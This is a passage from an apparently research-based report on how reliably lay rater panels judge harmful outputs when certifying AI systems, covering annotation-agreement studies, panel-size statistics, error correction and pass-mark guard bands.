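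Disagreement between raters means different things depending on whether a certifier asks for their opinions or asks them to apply a rule. Two raters who give different opinions may both have done the job well, and a low kappa mainly shows that the question divides people. When raters apply a rule, disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that it is unclear, and the certifier can try to fix either problem.

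Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly assigned 60 British crowdworkers to three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and could open detailed guidelines. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but got only a one-sentence definition, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

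Two people who gave their own view agreed 73.9% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. The short definition produced almost the same result, 72.5% and 0.15, as Ross's experiment would suggest. With the full guidelines, agreement rose to 93.7% and kappa to 0.78. Chance agreement, calculated from the published figures, was between 67% and 71% in all three groups, so the rise did not occur merely because one label became rarer.

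This is the best evidence that instructions can make lay raters consistent, even without a training session, but it comes from a single experiment with short posts. Röttger and colleagues used only posts that had split three earlier raters two to one, so the kappa of 0.20 probably understates how much people's own views agree on ordinary material. They report how often raters agreed with one another, but not how often they applied the guidelines correctly.

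### Writing a rule that people can apply

*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists five points to settle before anyone labels hate speech: which groups count as targets, whether attacks on a society's dominant group count, whether it matters who is speaking, what kind of negative remark is enough, and what the remark might lead to. Under these criteria, a remark is hate speech only if it is connected with the target's membership of a group. "They should lock you up!" is therefore threatening but not hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a minority. Adding a slur for that minority would make it hate speech. Raters who have not been told this rule will decide such cases in different ways.

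*Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting AI models to new fields, cites an analysis in which 77% of guidelines for human evaluation of language software had at least one weakness. These weaknesses included ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales and a lack of instructions for unusual cases.

Splitting a verdict into smaller questions can make a rule easier to apply. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues, 2020) reports a test in Malta in which two groups of 12 people, mostly academics and students, read 15 online comments. One group decided whether each comment was hate speech under the Maltese Criminal Code's definition. The other group instead said whether the comment was negative, whom it targeted and how it expressed the attitude, and the researchers worked out the verdict from those answers. Agreement on the verdict was 76.8% with the legal definition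 and 84.6% with the smaller questions.

Assimakopoulos and colleagues report that Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.69, but they seem to have swapped two rows of results. Those values exactly match 76.8% and 84.6% agreement under Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters choosing between two labels agree by chance half the time. Fleiss' kappa cannot be higher than Randolph's when there are two labels, so it probably rose from 0.48 to 0.58. The increase is also fragile, because about two of the 15 comments changing from an even split to unanimity would be enough to produce it.

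Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, tried the same idea with criminal law. In a test with 156 invented posts, German prosecutors agreed closely about which were punishable, while lay people who had only the text of the law agreed very little. Lay people agreed more with one another and with the prosecutors when they used a decision tree that asked whether a post referred to a protected group and whether it incited hatred or violence.

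The improvement was limited when two lay people applied a tree of this kind to 1,000 posts, most of them real. Their kappa was 0.53 for whether a post mentioned any relevant group and 0.56 for whether it incited hatred or violence, but only 0.33 for whether it was punishable. Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts and disagree on the interpretation, but this can't fully explain the result, because the verdict followed automatically from the raters' other answers. A post counted as punishable only if a rater found both a protected group and incitement in it, so disagreement about either could lead to different verdicts. Only about 4% of the posts came out as punishable, which also lowers kappa. A certifier would face both problems when testing a system that rarely breaks a rule with several conditions.

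One branch of the tree also required a hard judgment. The two raters' kappa was 0.56 for inciting violence but 0.11 for inciting hatred. The guidelines follow German case law in defining inciting hatred as conduct both able and intended to create or intensify a hostile attitude. Raters could often point to a call for violence in the text, but they had to guess at the text's effect and the intention behind it.

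### What training consists of

Raters who must apply a long rule usually need some practice with it. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutoring systems, describes a typical sequence:

1. Raters read a guide to 11 categories of risk and 48 narrower risks, with examples of safe and unsafe answers.
2. For each category they study three worked examples, one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline, with the reasons for each label.
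3. They label 15 or 30 practice items alone.
4. They discuss their disagreements and the borderline cases as a group. Crowdworkers do this in a shared document, where a moderator answers them.
5. They start the real work only if their practice labels matched the fixed answers at least 80% of the time.

Some projects repeat the middle steps. For *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025), a test of software that detects harmful content, three professional annotators went through three rounds of calibration before the researchers judged their agreement sufficient. Other projects recalibrate during the work, because raters' judgments diverge over time or raters meet cases the practice items did not cover.

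*Thomson* recommends that people label independently before they discuss anything, so that the organisers can see where interpretations differ. Discussion can then settle many of the differences. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky and disagreed about 31 in a random sample. They resolved 21 of these through discussion and improved the guidelines. But they then disagreed about 163 posts in a set that Bluesky had moderated and 120 in a "near-moderated" set, and a third person had to decide every one. Practice on ordinary outputs may therefore do little to help raters agree on borderline ones, where a certifier most needs consistency.

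### Does training raise agreement?

Projects with trained raters often report high agreement, but that doesn't show how much the training contributed. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three experts trained on a detailed list of risks all gave the same label to 97.88% of the AI responses they judged. In *HarmThoughts* (2026), two groups of annotators who looked for harmful steps in AI models' written reasoning had kappas of 0.74 and 0.80. The experts had done similar work before, and the annotators had passed a screening test. Neither project had an untrained group for comparison.

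The clearest reported improvement comes from Myanmar. Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, recruited eight Burmese speakers who followed politics closely but were not specialists in hate speech. After a 90-minute training session, they worked in four pairs. Each day for four days, the members of each pair separately labelled the same 100 Facebook posts, then discussed their disagreements on a call with the trainer. Average agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% on the first day to 93% on the fourth.

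Most of that rise disappears after a correction for chance. On the first day, the eight people together labelled 286 of 800 items as hate speech, and on the fourth day only 43. The published counts imply chance agreement of about 59% on the first day and 90% on the fourth, so kappa would have risen only from about 0.24 to about 0.31. Nkemelu and colleagues preferred percent agreement because kappa can be very low when one label is rare. That concern is fair, but percent agreement cannot show that the feedback improved these raters' judgment.

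The raters' strictness changed far more than their agreement. In one pair, one rater flagged 59 of 100 posts on the first day and the other flagged 13 of the same posts. On the second day they flagged three and two. Across all eight raters, the share of posts flagged fell from 36% to 6% after one round of feedback. The researchers had shuffled the posts beforehand, so the drop is unlikely to be due to less hate speech in the later ones. The raters had probably learned to separate hate speech from other hostile language, as the guidelines required. Still, a certifier that measured harm before the first feedback call would have reported a rate six times as high as one that measured it the day after.

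In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) gave their raters much more training and support. They interviewed candidates from a staffing agency, formed two groups of four, and gave each person about seven hours of training and practice. The raters helped revise the definitions, then spent ten weeks looking through comments for qualities such as curiosity, moral outrage and "alienation", meaning language that treats others as inferior or as outsiders. Each week, the raters met to discuss their results and the comments they had found difficult.

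The trained raters' alphas ranged from 0.44 to 0.63, compared with 0.19 to 0.31 for crowdworkers who had labelled similar qualities in an earlier project without feedback. For alienation and moral outrage, the two qualities closest to harm, alpha was about 0.3 in the earlier project and just over 0.5 in the new one. But the new project had different raters, definitions, training and comments, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training. The pilot studies suggest that some of it came from better definitions. Alphas among untrained crowdworkers rose from 0.09–0.25 in one round to 0.12–0.43 in the next, after the researchers revised the definitions.

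Schmer-Galunder and colleagues also calculated alpha every week and found that it depended on the comments as well as the raters. In weeks with more toxic comments, qualities such as compassion rarely appeared, and agreement about them fell. A certifier that tracks raters this way would need to include some of the same kinds of items every week, or it might mistake a change in the items for a change in the raters. The weekly meetings still helped find problems in the definitions, some of which the raters noticed only after weeks of work.

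Khan, Shahzad and Malik (2021), in *Hate-Speech Detection in Roman-Urdu*, repeatedly revised their guidelines for labelling tweets in Roman Urdu (Urdu written in the Latin alphabet) until two annotators agreed well. On 500 tweets, the annotators' kappa was 0.87 for whether a tweet was hostile or neutral. However, one annotator was an author of the paper, and the size of the improvement is unknown because the paper gives no kappa for earlier versions of the guidelines. The annotators agreed less on whether hostile tweets were hateful or merely offensive, with a kappa of 0.71 on 100 hostile tweets. Of the 24 tweets that at least one annotator called hateful, both called 15 hateful.

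Agreement can rise for similar reasons in tasks unrelated to harm. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise. Their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.018 in the first practice set to 0.454 in the third, but the sharpest rise came after the topics they had to consider were narrowed.

| Study | What changed | Random assignment? | Agreement before or without the change | Agreement after or with it |
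|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Short definition | Yes | Alpha 0.18–0.29 across both groups | No consistent rise |
| Röttger and colleagues | Detailed guidelines instead of raters' own view | Yes | Kappa 0.20 | Kappa 0.78 |
| Wessel and colleagues | Longer definitions | Yes | Alpha 0.35 | Alpha 0.40 |
| Assimakopoulos and colleagues | Smaller questions instead of a legal definition | Not stated | 76.8% | 84.6% |
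| Nkemelu and colleagues | Practice, feedback and posts | No | 68.75% | 93% |
| Schmer-Galunder and colleagues | Training, definitions, raters and comments, all at once | No | Alpha 0.19–0.31 | Alpha 0.44–0.63 |
| Khan and colleagues | Guidelines and tweets | No | Not reported | Kappa 0.87 |
| *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* | Practice, guidelines, topics and texts | No | Alpha 0.018 | Alpha 0.454 |

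The three experiments that assigned people at random varied only the written instructions. Nobody appears to have published a randomised comparison of trained and untrained raters of harm, even in 2025 or 2026. Comparisons across projects are weak evidence, but they suggest that training helps little. Hakimi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which trained annotators of TikTok comments had a kappa of 0.40, no better than the alphas of 0.43 and 0.49 among Hakimi's own crowdworkers. The students whom Atil and colleagues trained in three rounds did only slightly better, at 0.56. Training also does not make different kinds of rater interchangeable. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites a study by Waseem in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, although both groups had been trained.

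A certifier could run the missing experiment with little extra work while preparing its own raters. It would give all the recruits the same written rule, train a random half of them, and have everyone label the same outputs. Comparing agreement within the trained and untrained groups would show whether training made raters more consistent. Comparing the share of outputs each group flagged would show whether it made them stricter or more lenient, and checking both groups' labels against careful reference labels would show whether it made them more accurate.

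### Whose judgment is it after training?

Trained raters may agree only because they have learned to give the rule-writer's opinion rather than their own. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, argue that it may be a mistake to assume that every example of hate speech has one correct label. People weigh the threat of violence, the insult to human dignity and the effect on the target differently, so the minority labels that researchers usually discard can carry information. If training stops raters from giving those labels, that information is never recorded.

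Röttger's experiment supports part of this objection. People were randomly assigned to receive the guidelines, so those who received them presumably held opinions as varied as those of the people who gave their own view. The guidelines kept those opinions out of the labels, but there is no reason to think they changed anyone's mind. The kappa of 0.78 in that group therefore does not show whether the public agrees on what is hateful.

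Other pressures can have the same effect. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues raised one group's pay partly because its agreement was good, and raters who know that agreement can raise their pay have a reason to suppress unusual opinions. None of the raters who answered the survey placed themselves at or to the right of the political centre, and one said that it was hard to stay unbiased about far-right politics. A group like this may agree partly because its members already think alike.

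Raters can apply a rule consistently even if the rule is bad. Under Khan's guidelines, annotators judge each sentence on its own and should not normally call it hostile if they need other sentences to tell whom a pronoun refers to. Quotations from scripture count as neutral. Both instructions remove difficult decisions and so probably raise agreement. But a chatbot that wrote "they should all be driven out" in reply to a question about refugees could pass, although any reader of the conversation would know who "they" were.

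The usual reply is that a certificate is supposed to apply a published rule, because a company cannot prepare for unwritten requirements that vary with the raters. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines let people examine the chosen view and object to it. When untrained raters give their own views, nobody can see which standards they used. This reply seems right for a certificate that claims only that a system follows a stated rule.

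But having raters apply a set rule gives up much of the reason for using lay raters. If their task is to set their own views aside, they do not make the certificate more legitimate, and a certifier might as well use trained staff or an AI model that applies the rule equally well. The public's judgment could then shape the certificate only when the rule is written. Röttger and colleagues warn that this process can leave out minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. A certifier could first survey a broad group of people about what they find harmful, then draft the rule from the results and train a separate panel to apply it.

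A standard can also include a community's views by drawing on its past decisions. In *Case Law Grounding* (2023), 95 people judged Reddit comments or rated the toxicity of social media posts, using either written rules or up to 15 similar cases already decided by the relevant community or group. Those given past cases marked the ones that applied, and these determined the verdict. In four of the five groups, the resulting verdicts matched the group's own decisions more often than rule-based verdicts did, by 16 to 23 percentage points. When the same people saw the cases but could decide for themselves, their verdicts in those four groups were no more accurate than rule-based ones. The improvement therefore came from binding people to earlier decisions, which also leaves less room for their own views. The study measured accuracy, not agreement between raters, and relying on past decisions can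 perpetuate old prejudices.

A published rule also leaves some cases undecided. Khurana and colleagues note that even courts struggle to interpret hate speech laws consistently, and they hope only that a clear definition will limit subjective judgment to borderline cases. That would help certifiers only a little, because a system nearly ready for certification will produce mostly borderline failures.

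Outsiders may not be able to tell which standard the raters applied from the published guidelines alone. The raters in Myanmar were given written guidelines, reviewed by legal experts, before they labelled their first post. The share of posts they flagged fell sixfold after they had talked to one another and to the trainer, with no reported change to the guidelines. A certifier that relies on trained raters would therefore have to publish the worked examples and the decisions reached in discussion as well as the guidelines, and report how much the measured rate of harm changed during training.

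## Would a second panel pass the same system?

Two large lay panels from the same pool will usually rank a system's outputs similarly, even if individual members often disagree. But one panel may be stricter throughout and so measure a higher rate of harm, and certification depends on that rate. A second panel might therefore fail a system that the first passed, even when panel reliability (the match between the combined verdicts of two such panels) is high.

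### What averaging does

Suppose that each rating is the average score the whole pool would give the output, plus a deviation peculiar to the rater. Let V be the variance between outputs and E the variance of the deviations. The reliability of a single rater is the intraclass correlation, r = V / (V + E). If k people rate each output and their deviations are independent, averaging leaves V unchanged and divides E by k. The reliability of the average is therefore V / (V + E/k), which simplifies to:

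R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910. R is also the correlation to expect between the average scores of two panels of size k. Solving for k gives the panel size needed for a chosen reliability:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

If r is 0.25, a panel needs 0.80 × 0.75 / (0.25 × 0.20) = 12 raters to reach 0.80, and 27 to reach 0.90. The last step is expensive at every level of r:

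| Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.80 | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 27 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 6 |

A certifier can't take r from a published dataset, because r falls as harmful outputs become rarer. If raters flag 80% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, r is 0.58 when half of the outputs are harmful and 0.18 when 2% are. To reach a reliability of 0.80, a panel needs three raters in the first case and about 18 in the second.

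### Tests with real panels

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on a task unrelated to harm. They used WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people had scored from 1 to 10 for similarity of meaning. The original project, nearly twenty years earlier, had averaged the scores of 13 people. Wong and Paritosh repeated it twice with crowdworkers, collecting 13 new scores for each pair each time. For every number of scores from 1 to 13, they averaged that many scores per pair from each repetition and calculated how well the two sets of averages agreed.

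Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.574 with one rater to 0.940 with 13, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts from the single-rater figure. Wong and Paritosh also estimated r from two scores per pair, and the resulting curve stayed close to the measured one up to 13 raters. A certifier could therefore estimate the panel size it needs by applying the formula to a small pilot with two raters per output. By the formula, reliability reaches 0.87 with five raters, and the next eight add less than 0.08.

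Hate speech judgments of the refugee-crisis tweets are closer to harm judgments. The two groups' judgments correlated at 0.895, about what the formula predicts, despite the low agreement among individuals. For panels of different sizes, the expected correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With individual alphas between 0.18 and 0.29, that gives 0.86 to 0.92 for groups of 25 and 31. But Ross and colleagues compared only 20 tweets, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.96. Their experiment was also not a clean repetition, since only one of the groups saw a definition of hate speech.

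*A multidimensional measurement of photorealistic avatar quality of experience* (2024) reports a larger test of repeatability, in which crowdworkers scored video clips of computer-generated people. The researchers ran the test five times on separate days, with no worker in more than one run and about 22 votes per clip. The average correlation between runs was 0.968 for individual clips and 0.987 for each avatar type's average score. These panels judged quality, not harm, and the clips probably differed more obviously than a well-tested chatbot's outputs would.

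### Where the formula stops working

The Spearman-Brown formula applies to average scores, but many panels vote. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent coefficient for majority votes, whose reliability can be very different from that of averages. Suppose that 10% of raters would flag each output in one half of a sample, and 40% would flag each output in the other half. The reliability of one rater is 0.12, so the average scores of two panels of 25 would have a reliability of 0.77. With majority voting, each panel would pass nearly all of the first half and fail only about 15% of the second, and which outputs failed would be mostly due to chance. The kappa between the two panels' verdicts would be 0.08. If the same people gave the same ratings but six flags out of 25 were enough to fail an output, kappa would be 0.88.

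A certifier that uses votes should therefore measure the reliability of its verdicts directly. Wong and Paritosh recommend having two panels judge the same outputs and calculating an ordinary coefficient, such as kappa, from the panels' combined verdicts. Another method, the bootstrap, doesn't require a second panel. A computer simulates new panels by repeatedly drawing at random from the ratings each output received. This works best with about 20 or more ratings per output, and it can't show how people outside the original panel would have voted.

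The formula also treats raters as interchangeable members of one pool. If another certifier recruits in a different country or through a different company, the two panels may disagree more than the formula predicts, however large they are. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) proposes repeating a data collection under similar or different conditions and reporting how stable the results are. The paper applies this method to nine existing collections that researchers had repeated at various intervals, with similar or different raters. For a certifier, repeating the ratings with newly recruited people would be a stricter test than a calculation from the first panel's ratings.

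Averaging cannot remove a mistake that most raters share. Suppose a system's answer gives a dangerous dose, and only 30% of lay people would recognise the danger. A panel of nine that decides by majority would fail the answer about 10% of the time, while a panel of 101 would almost never fail it. Two panels of 101 would almost always agree on the wrong verdict, so enlarging the panel in this case makes the verdict more reliable but less valid.

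Two groups' judgments can also correlate highly when their standards differ, as with the refugee-crisis tweets, where one group wanted to ban nearly twice as many as the other. To find out whether a second panel would pass the same system, a certifier should compare the rates the panels measure as well as their rankings.

### Two panels and one pass mark

Suppose that 1% of a system's outputs are truly harmful and that two panels each flag 90% of the harmful ones. Panel A wrongly flags 1% of the harmless outputs and Panel B wrongly flags 3%. The certifier refuses a certificate if the measured rate of harm is above 3%. For 10,000 outputs, the expected results are:

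| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 100 harmful outputs | 90 | 90 |
| Flags on the 9,900 harmless outputs | 99 | 297 |
| Measured rate of harm | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

The panels are equally good at finding harm. If they make their mistakes independently, they agree on 96% of the outputs. A two-point gap in how often they flag harmless outputs is also small compared with the 30-point drop in flags among the raters in Myanmar after one round of feedback.

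Testing more outputs would make the panels disagree more often. With 500 outputs, random variation leads Panel B to pass the system about one time in five, so the panels sometimes agree. With 10,000, Panel A would almost always pass it and Panel B would almost always fail it. This is because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of each panel's own rate, and those rates are on opposite sides of the pass mark.

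Because harm is so rare here, Panel A's measured rate would fall by 0.1 points if it caught 80% of harmful outputs instead of 90%, but would rise by about 1 point if it flagged one more of every hundred harmless outputs. A certifier that checks its raters mainly on obviously harmful examples would learn little about how often they wrongly flag harmless outputs, which is the error most likely to reverse its verdict.

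### Correcting for a panel's errors

If the certifier knows how often a panel makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the measured rate. Let s be the share of harmful outputs that the panel flags and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes for AI models that judge other models, gives the true rate as:

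true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

The corrected harm rate is (1.89% − 1%) / 0.89 for Panel A and (3.87% − 3%) / 0.87 for Panel B. Both equal 1%, so the two panels' results are consistent.

In practice the certifier has to estimate s and f, and those estimates are uncertain too. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a certification test that allows for this, again for AI judges. The test starts from the assumption that the system's true harm rate is at or above the permitted rate, m, and certifies the system only if the evidence against this is strong enough. It first converts m into the rate that this particular judge would report for a system exactly at the limit:

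m′ = f + (s − f)m

With m at 3%, m′ is 3.7% for Panel A and 5.6% for Panel B. The test then subtracts a safety margin. If the certifier accepts a 5% risk of certifying a system that is exactly at the limit, the measured rate has to be below:

m′ − 1.645 × √[m′(1 − m′)/n + m²s(1 − s)/a + (1 − m)²f(1 − f)/b]

Here n is the number of outputs the panel judged, and a and b are the numbers of harmful and harmless items in a calibration set whose correct labels the certifier knows. The three terms under the square root represent the uncertainty in the measured rate, in s, and in f.

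Suppose Panel B judges 2,000 outputs and has a calibration set of 50 harmful and 200 harmless items. If the estimates of s and f are exactly right, the system needs a measured rate below 3.5% to pass. The expected rate is 3.9%, so the certifier would refuse a certificate to a system whose true rate is a third of the permitted rate. With 1,000 harmless calibration items, the limit rises to 4.4% and the system passes. Adding more harmful items would make almost no difference. Panel A would pass the system with either calibration set.

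The correction needs trustworthy labels, which raises the question of why the certifier needs the panel at all. If experts have already labelled a random sample of the system's outputs, the certifier could test the system on that sample alone. Feng and colleagues show that, with large samples, a judge's additional labels make the test more powerful only if:

(s − f)² > [m²s(1 − s)/h + (1 − m)²f(1 − f)/(1 − h)] / [h(1 − h)]

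Here h is the system's true harm rate. With h at 1% and m at 3%, the left side of the condition is 0.79 for Panel A and the right side is 1.77. For Panel B, they are 0.76 and 3.61, so neither panel meets the condition. Even a panel that caught 90% of harmful outputs and never flagged a harmless one would narrowly miss it. When harm is this rare, a certifier can learn more from a few expert labels on a random sample than from using those labels to correct any number of lay verdicts.

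Lay panels compare better if the certifier can reuse one calibration set for many systems, which spreads the cost of expert labels. But harmless outputs from a cautious tutoring system may look less alarming than those from a medical chatbot, so a panel's false-flag rate on one may not apply to the other. Feng and colleagues also mention prediction-powered inference, which combines the trusted labels with the judge's labels without modelling the judge's mistakes. In their experiments it usually did better than their own test, though it gives less information about why a judge is unreliable.

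Both methods assume that each calibration item has a correct label. Feng and colleagues say that extending their test to subjective tasks is still unsolved, because people disagree about the reference labels. If Panels A and B differ because they disagree about what is insulting, the certifier has to choose between their views before it can call either panel's extra flags false.

### More outputs or more raters?

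A certifier with a budget for 5,000 ratings could have one person judge each of 5,000 outputs, or five people judge each of 1,000. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares this choice to reviewing a restaurant, where a thousand people could each try one meal or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals. Researchers have usually collected one to five ratings per item, which Korn and Welty argue is often too few.

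The main study on this question is *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fitted a simulation to five sets of ratings, which covered toxic comments, offensive language, chatbot safety and tweets about jobs. One simulated AI model gave answers with the same distribution as the human ratings, and another gave answers with added noise. The researchers varied the number of items and the number of ratings per item to find the smallest total number of ratings that would reliably show which model was worse.

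The best number of raters per item depended on how models were compared with humans. When the comparison used each model's most common answer and the most common human answer, one or two raters per item usually worked best. In one simulation based on the toxicity data, the better model came out ahead 86% of the time with 2,500 items and one rater each, but only 41% of the time with 25 items and 100 raters each. Some of that drop is presumably due to ties, which are common with only 25 items. When the comparison used the whole split of opinion on each item, which distinguishes a 60–40 split from a 90–10 split, the best designs had far more raters per item. For the chatbot safety data, the smallest successful design had 500 ratings, with 80 raters per conversation.

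That design would not work for certification, because 500 ratings at 80 per conversation cover only about six conversations. If 1% of a system's outputs are harmful, a sample of six has about a 6% chance of including a harmful one. So few conversations were enough in the simulation because the noise affected the worse model's answers in general, whereas real harms may be confined to a few subjects.

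In other studies, the number of ratings needed per item also depends on the measure. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated graded ratings and found that even five to ten per item were too few for many common measures. With a fixed budget, up to 100 ratings per item could give more repeatable results. But in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), where crowdworkers helped test explanations of what individual units in an AI model respond to, one or two raters per input gave the lowest expected error for most budgets. The study used two raters per input and 90 inputs per unit.

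None of these studies estimated a harm rate for a pass or a fail, but the mathematics for that is fairly simple. Suppose that a certifier buys B ratings, with k ratings per output, and reports the share of all ratings that are flags. If σ² is the variance of a single rating and a different person gives each rating, the variance of the reported share is:

σ²(1 + (k − 1)r) / B

For a fixed total number of ratings, the variance is smallest when each output is rated once (k = 1). If the correlation r between ratings of the same output is 0.25, collecting five ratings per output doubles the variance, because those ratings partly duplicate one another. For estimating how often people flag a system's outputs, it is better to use every rating on a new output.

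The share of individual flags is a poor estimate of harm, however, if raters often flag harmless outputs by accident. If raters catch 80% of harmful outputs and flag 5% of harmless ones, a system with 2% harmful outputs again has a measured rate of 6.5%. With one rater for each of 5,000 outputs, the standard error would be about 0.35 points. If five raters instead decided each of 1,000 outputs by majority vote and made their mistakes independently, the panel would catch 94% of the harmful outputs and flag only about 0.1% of the harmless ones. The measured rate would then be 2.0%, which matches the true rate, though the standard error would be slightly larger, at about 0.44 points.

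This advantage depends on the mistakes being independent. If the 5% of false flags come from a few harmless outputs that nearly everyone misreads, five raters will flag them just as one would. Real panels probably make both independent and shared mistakes. A pilot in which several people rate the same harmless outputs would show how concentrated the false flags are, and therefore how much voting would help.

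The number of different people matters as well as the number of ratings. The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treated each item's ratings as unrelated to every other item's, although one person normally rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped this assumption by resampling real raters along with their ratings. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart by their most common answers from 500 to 2,500. The researchers tried only certain totals, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the real increase could be between twofold and tenfold.

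A small panel may happen to be strict or lenient, so a second panel could reach a different decision about the same system. Suppose the rates at which individual people flag outputs have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The average rate for a panel of nine then has a standard deviation of 2 points (6/√9), however many outputs they read. If the nine people each judge the same 1,000 outputs, the certifier gets 9,000 ratings. Having 300 people judge 30 outputs each would produce the same number of ratings and reduce this standard deviation to about 0.35 points. However, the certifier would have to recruit and instruct more people, and would have less evidence about how well each one judges.

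### Results close to the pass mark

Testing laboratories already have rules for results close to a limit. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for their competence, requires a laboratory that declares a pass or fail to have a decision rule for how it accounts for measurement uncertainty. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, warns that a verdict on a result exactly at the limit can have a 50% chance of being wrong. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from the British accreditation service, calls a decision that never considers uncertainty "worthless".

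The usual remedy is a guard band, a margin between the official limit and the result a product needs to pass. UKAS notes that laboratories typically set its width equal to the 95% uncertainty, so a product exactly on the limit has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing. ILAC also describes a rule with four outcomes. A result below the guard band is a pass, one inside it is a conditional pass, one just above the limit is a conditional fail, and one further above is a fail.

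The guard band has to cover differences between panels as well as chance in which outputs they read. With a pass mark of 3% and 2,000 outputs, sampling alone gives a 95% uncertainty of about 0.7 points. The system would pass below 2.3% and fail above 3.7%, so Panel A's 1.9% would be a clear pass and Panel B's 3.9% a clear fail. If rates from different panels also vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the total uncertainty rises to about 1.7 points and the limits move to 1.3% and 4.7%. Panel A's result then becomes a conditional pass and Panel B's a conditional fail, which reflects what the certifier knows much more fairly. Quadrupling the number of outputs would reduce the uncertainty only to about 1.6 points.

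A certifier needs several panels to estimate how much results vary between panels. Two panels can reveal a problem but hardly measure it, because a standard deviation based on two values is so uncertain. From Panels A and B alone, the usual 95% interval for the average of such panels would be 2.9% plus or minus nearly 13 points. With five panels and the same spread of results, the margin would be about 1.7 points. Each of the five could judge a random fifth of the outputs instead of the whole sample, which would keep the total number of ratings the same but increase the sampling error in each panel's rate.

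A guard band can sit on either side of the limit, depending on which mistake is worse. Police who issue speeding tickets need to be highly confident that a driver exceeded the limit, so the guard band protects the driver. The World Anti-Doping Agency likewise adds a margin to the permitted level, and laboratories report a violation only when a result exceeds the total. If a certificate is supposed to protect the public, the margin belongs below the pass mark, and the uncertainty counts against a company with a borderline system. The company will then prefer certifiers that report little uncertainty. The anti-doping rules avoid a similar problem by using the same margin for every laboratory, whatever its precision.

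Another possible outcome is a retest, which UKAS includes in one of its sample rules. Retests need a strict limit. Panel B, judging 500 outputs, would pass the system in the example about 19% of the time. A company that could repeat the test with a fresh sample until it passed would have about a 65% chance of passing within five attempts. A certifier can prevent this by combining the results of all the attempts instead of counting only the latest one. ILAC expects the laboratory and the customer to agree on the decision rule before any measurement, and a certifier could set the number of retests at the same time.

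UKAS also covers tests that rely on a person's judgment, such as an inspector classifying the fading of a piece of cloth as "moderate". UKAS says that it makes no sense to calculate an uncertainty for such a word, so the sample report instead gives the inspector's false-classification rate in a proficiency test, which is below 0.5%. A certifier could similarly publish its panel's false-flag rate beside the measured rate of harm. Even at a false-flag rate of 0.5%, about a third of all flags would be false if 1% of outputs were harmful and the panel caught 90% of them.

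## Do lay juries decide consistently when they deliberate?

Online juries were only moderately consistent in the most direct test of this question. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested whether the same jury would decide two similar cases alike. Jurors who know they have met before may stand by their first verdict, so the researchers changed participants' pseudonyms between cases. The same people then deliberated on the second case without recognising the group.

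Hu and colleagues found that juries were as consistent as individuals. They had expected the juries to be inconsistent, because earlier research suggested that a few chance remarks at the start of a discussion could lead to different verdicts in similar cases. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal site, 1,403 people took part in 259 online trials, discussing the cases by text, and the juries matched their earlier decisions about 63% of the time. "Nominal groups", which the researchers formed by combining the decisions of people who had not talked to one another, matched their earlier decisions only about 46% of the time.

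A rate of 63% is not high. If each case had two equally common verdicts, coin flips would match half the time, so kappa would be (0.63 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.26, and the nominal groups would have done no better than chance. However, the second case was only similar to the first, and a jury may have had good reasons to decide it differently. Juries would presumably be more consistent if they judged the same chatbot answer twice.

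The experiment also measured whether a jury agrees with itself, but a certifier needs to know whether different juries would agree with each other. Self-agreement limits agreement between juries, as it does between individual raters, so two different juries would probably have matched on these parallel cases at most about 63% of the time.

### Why voting can reduce consistency

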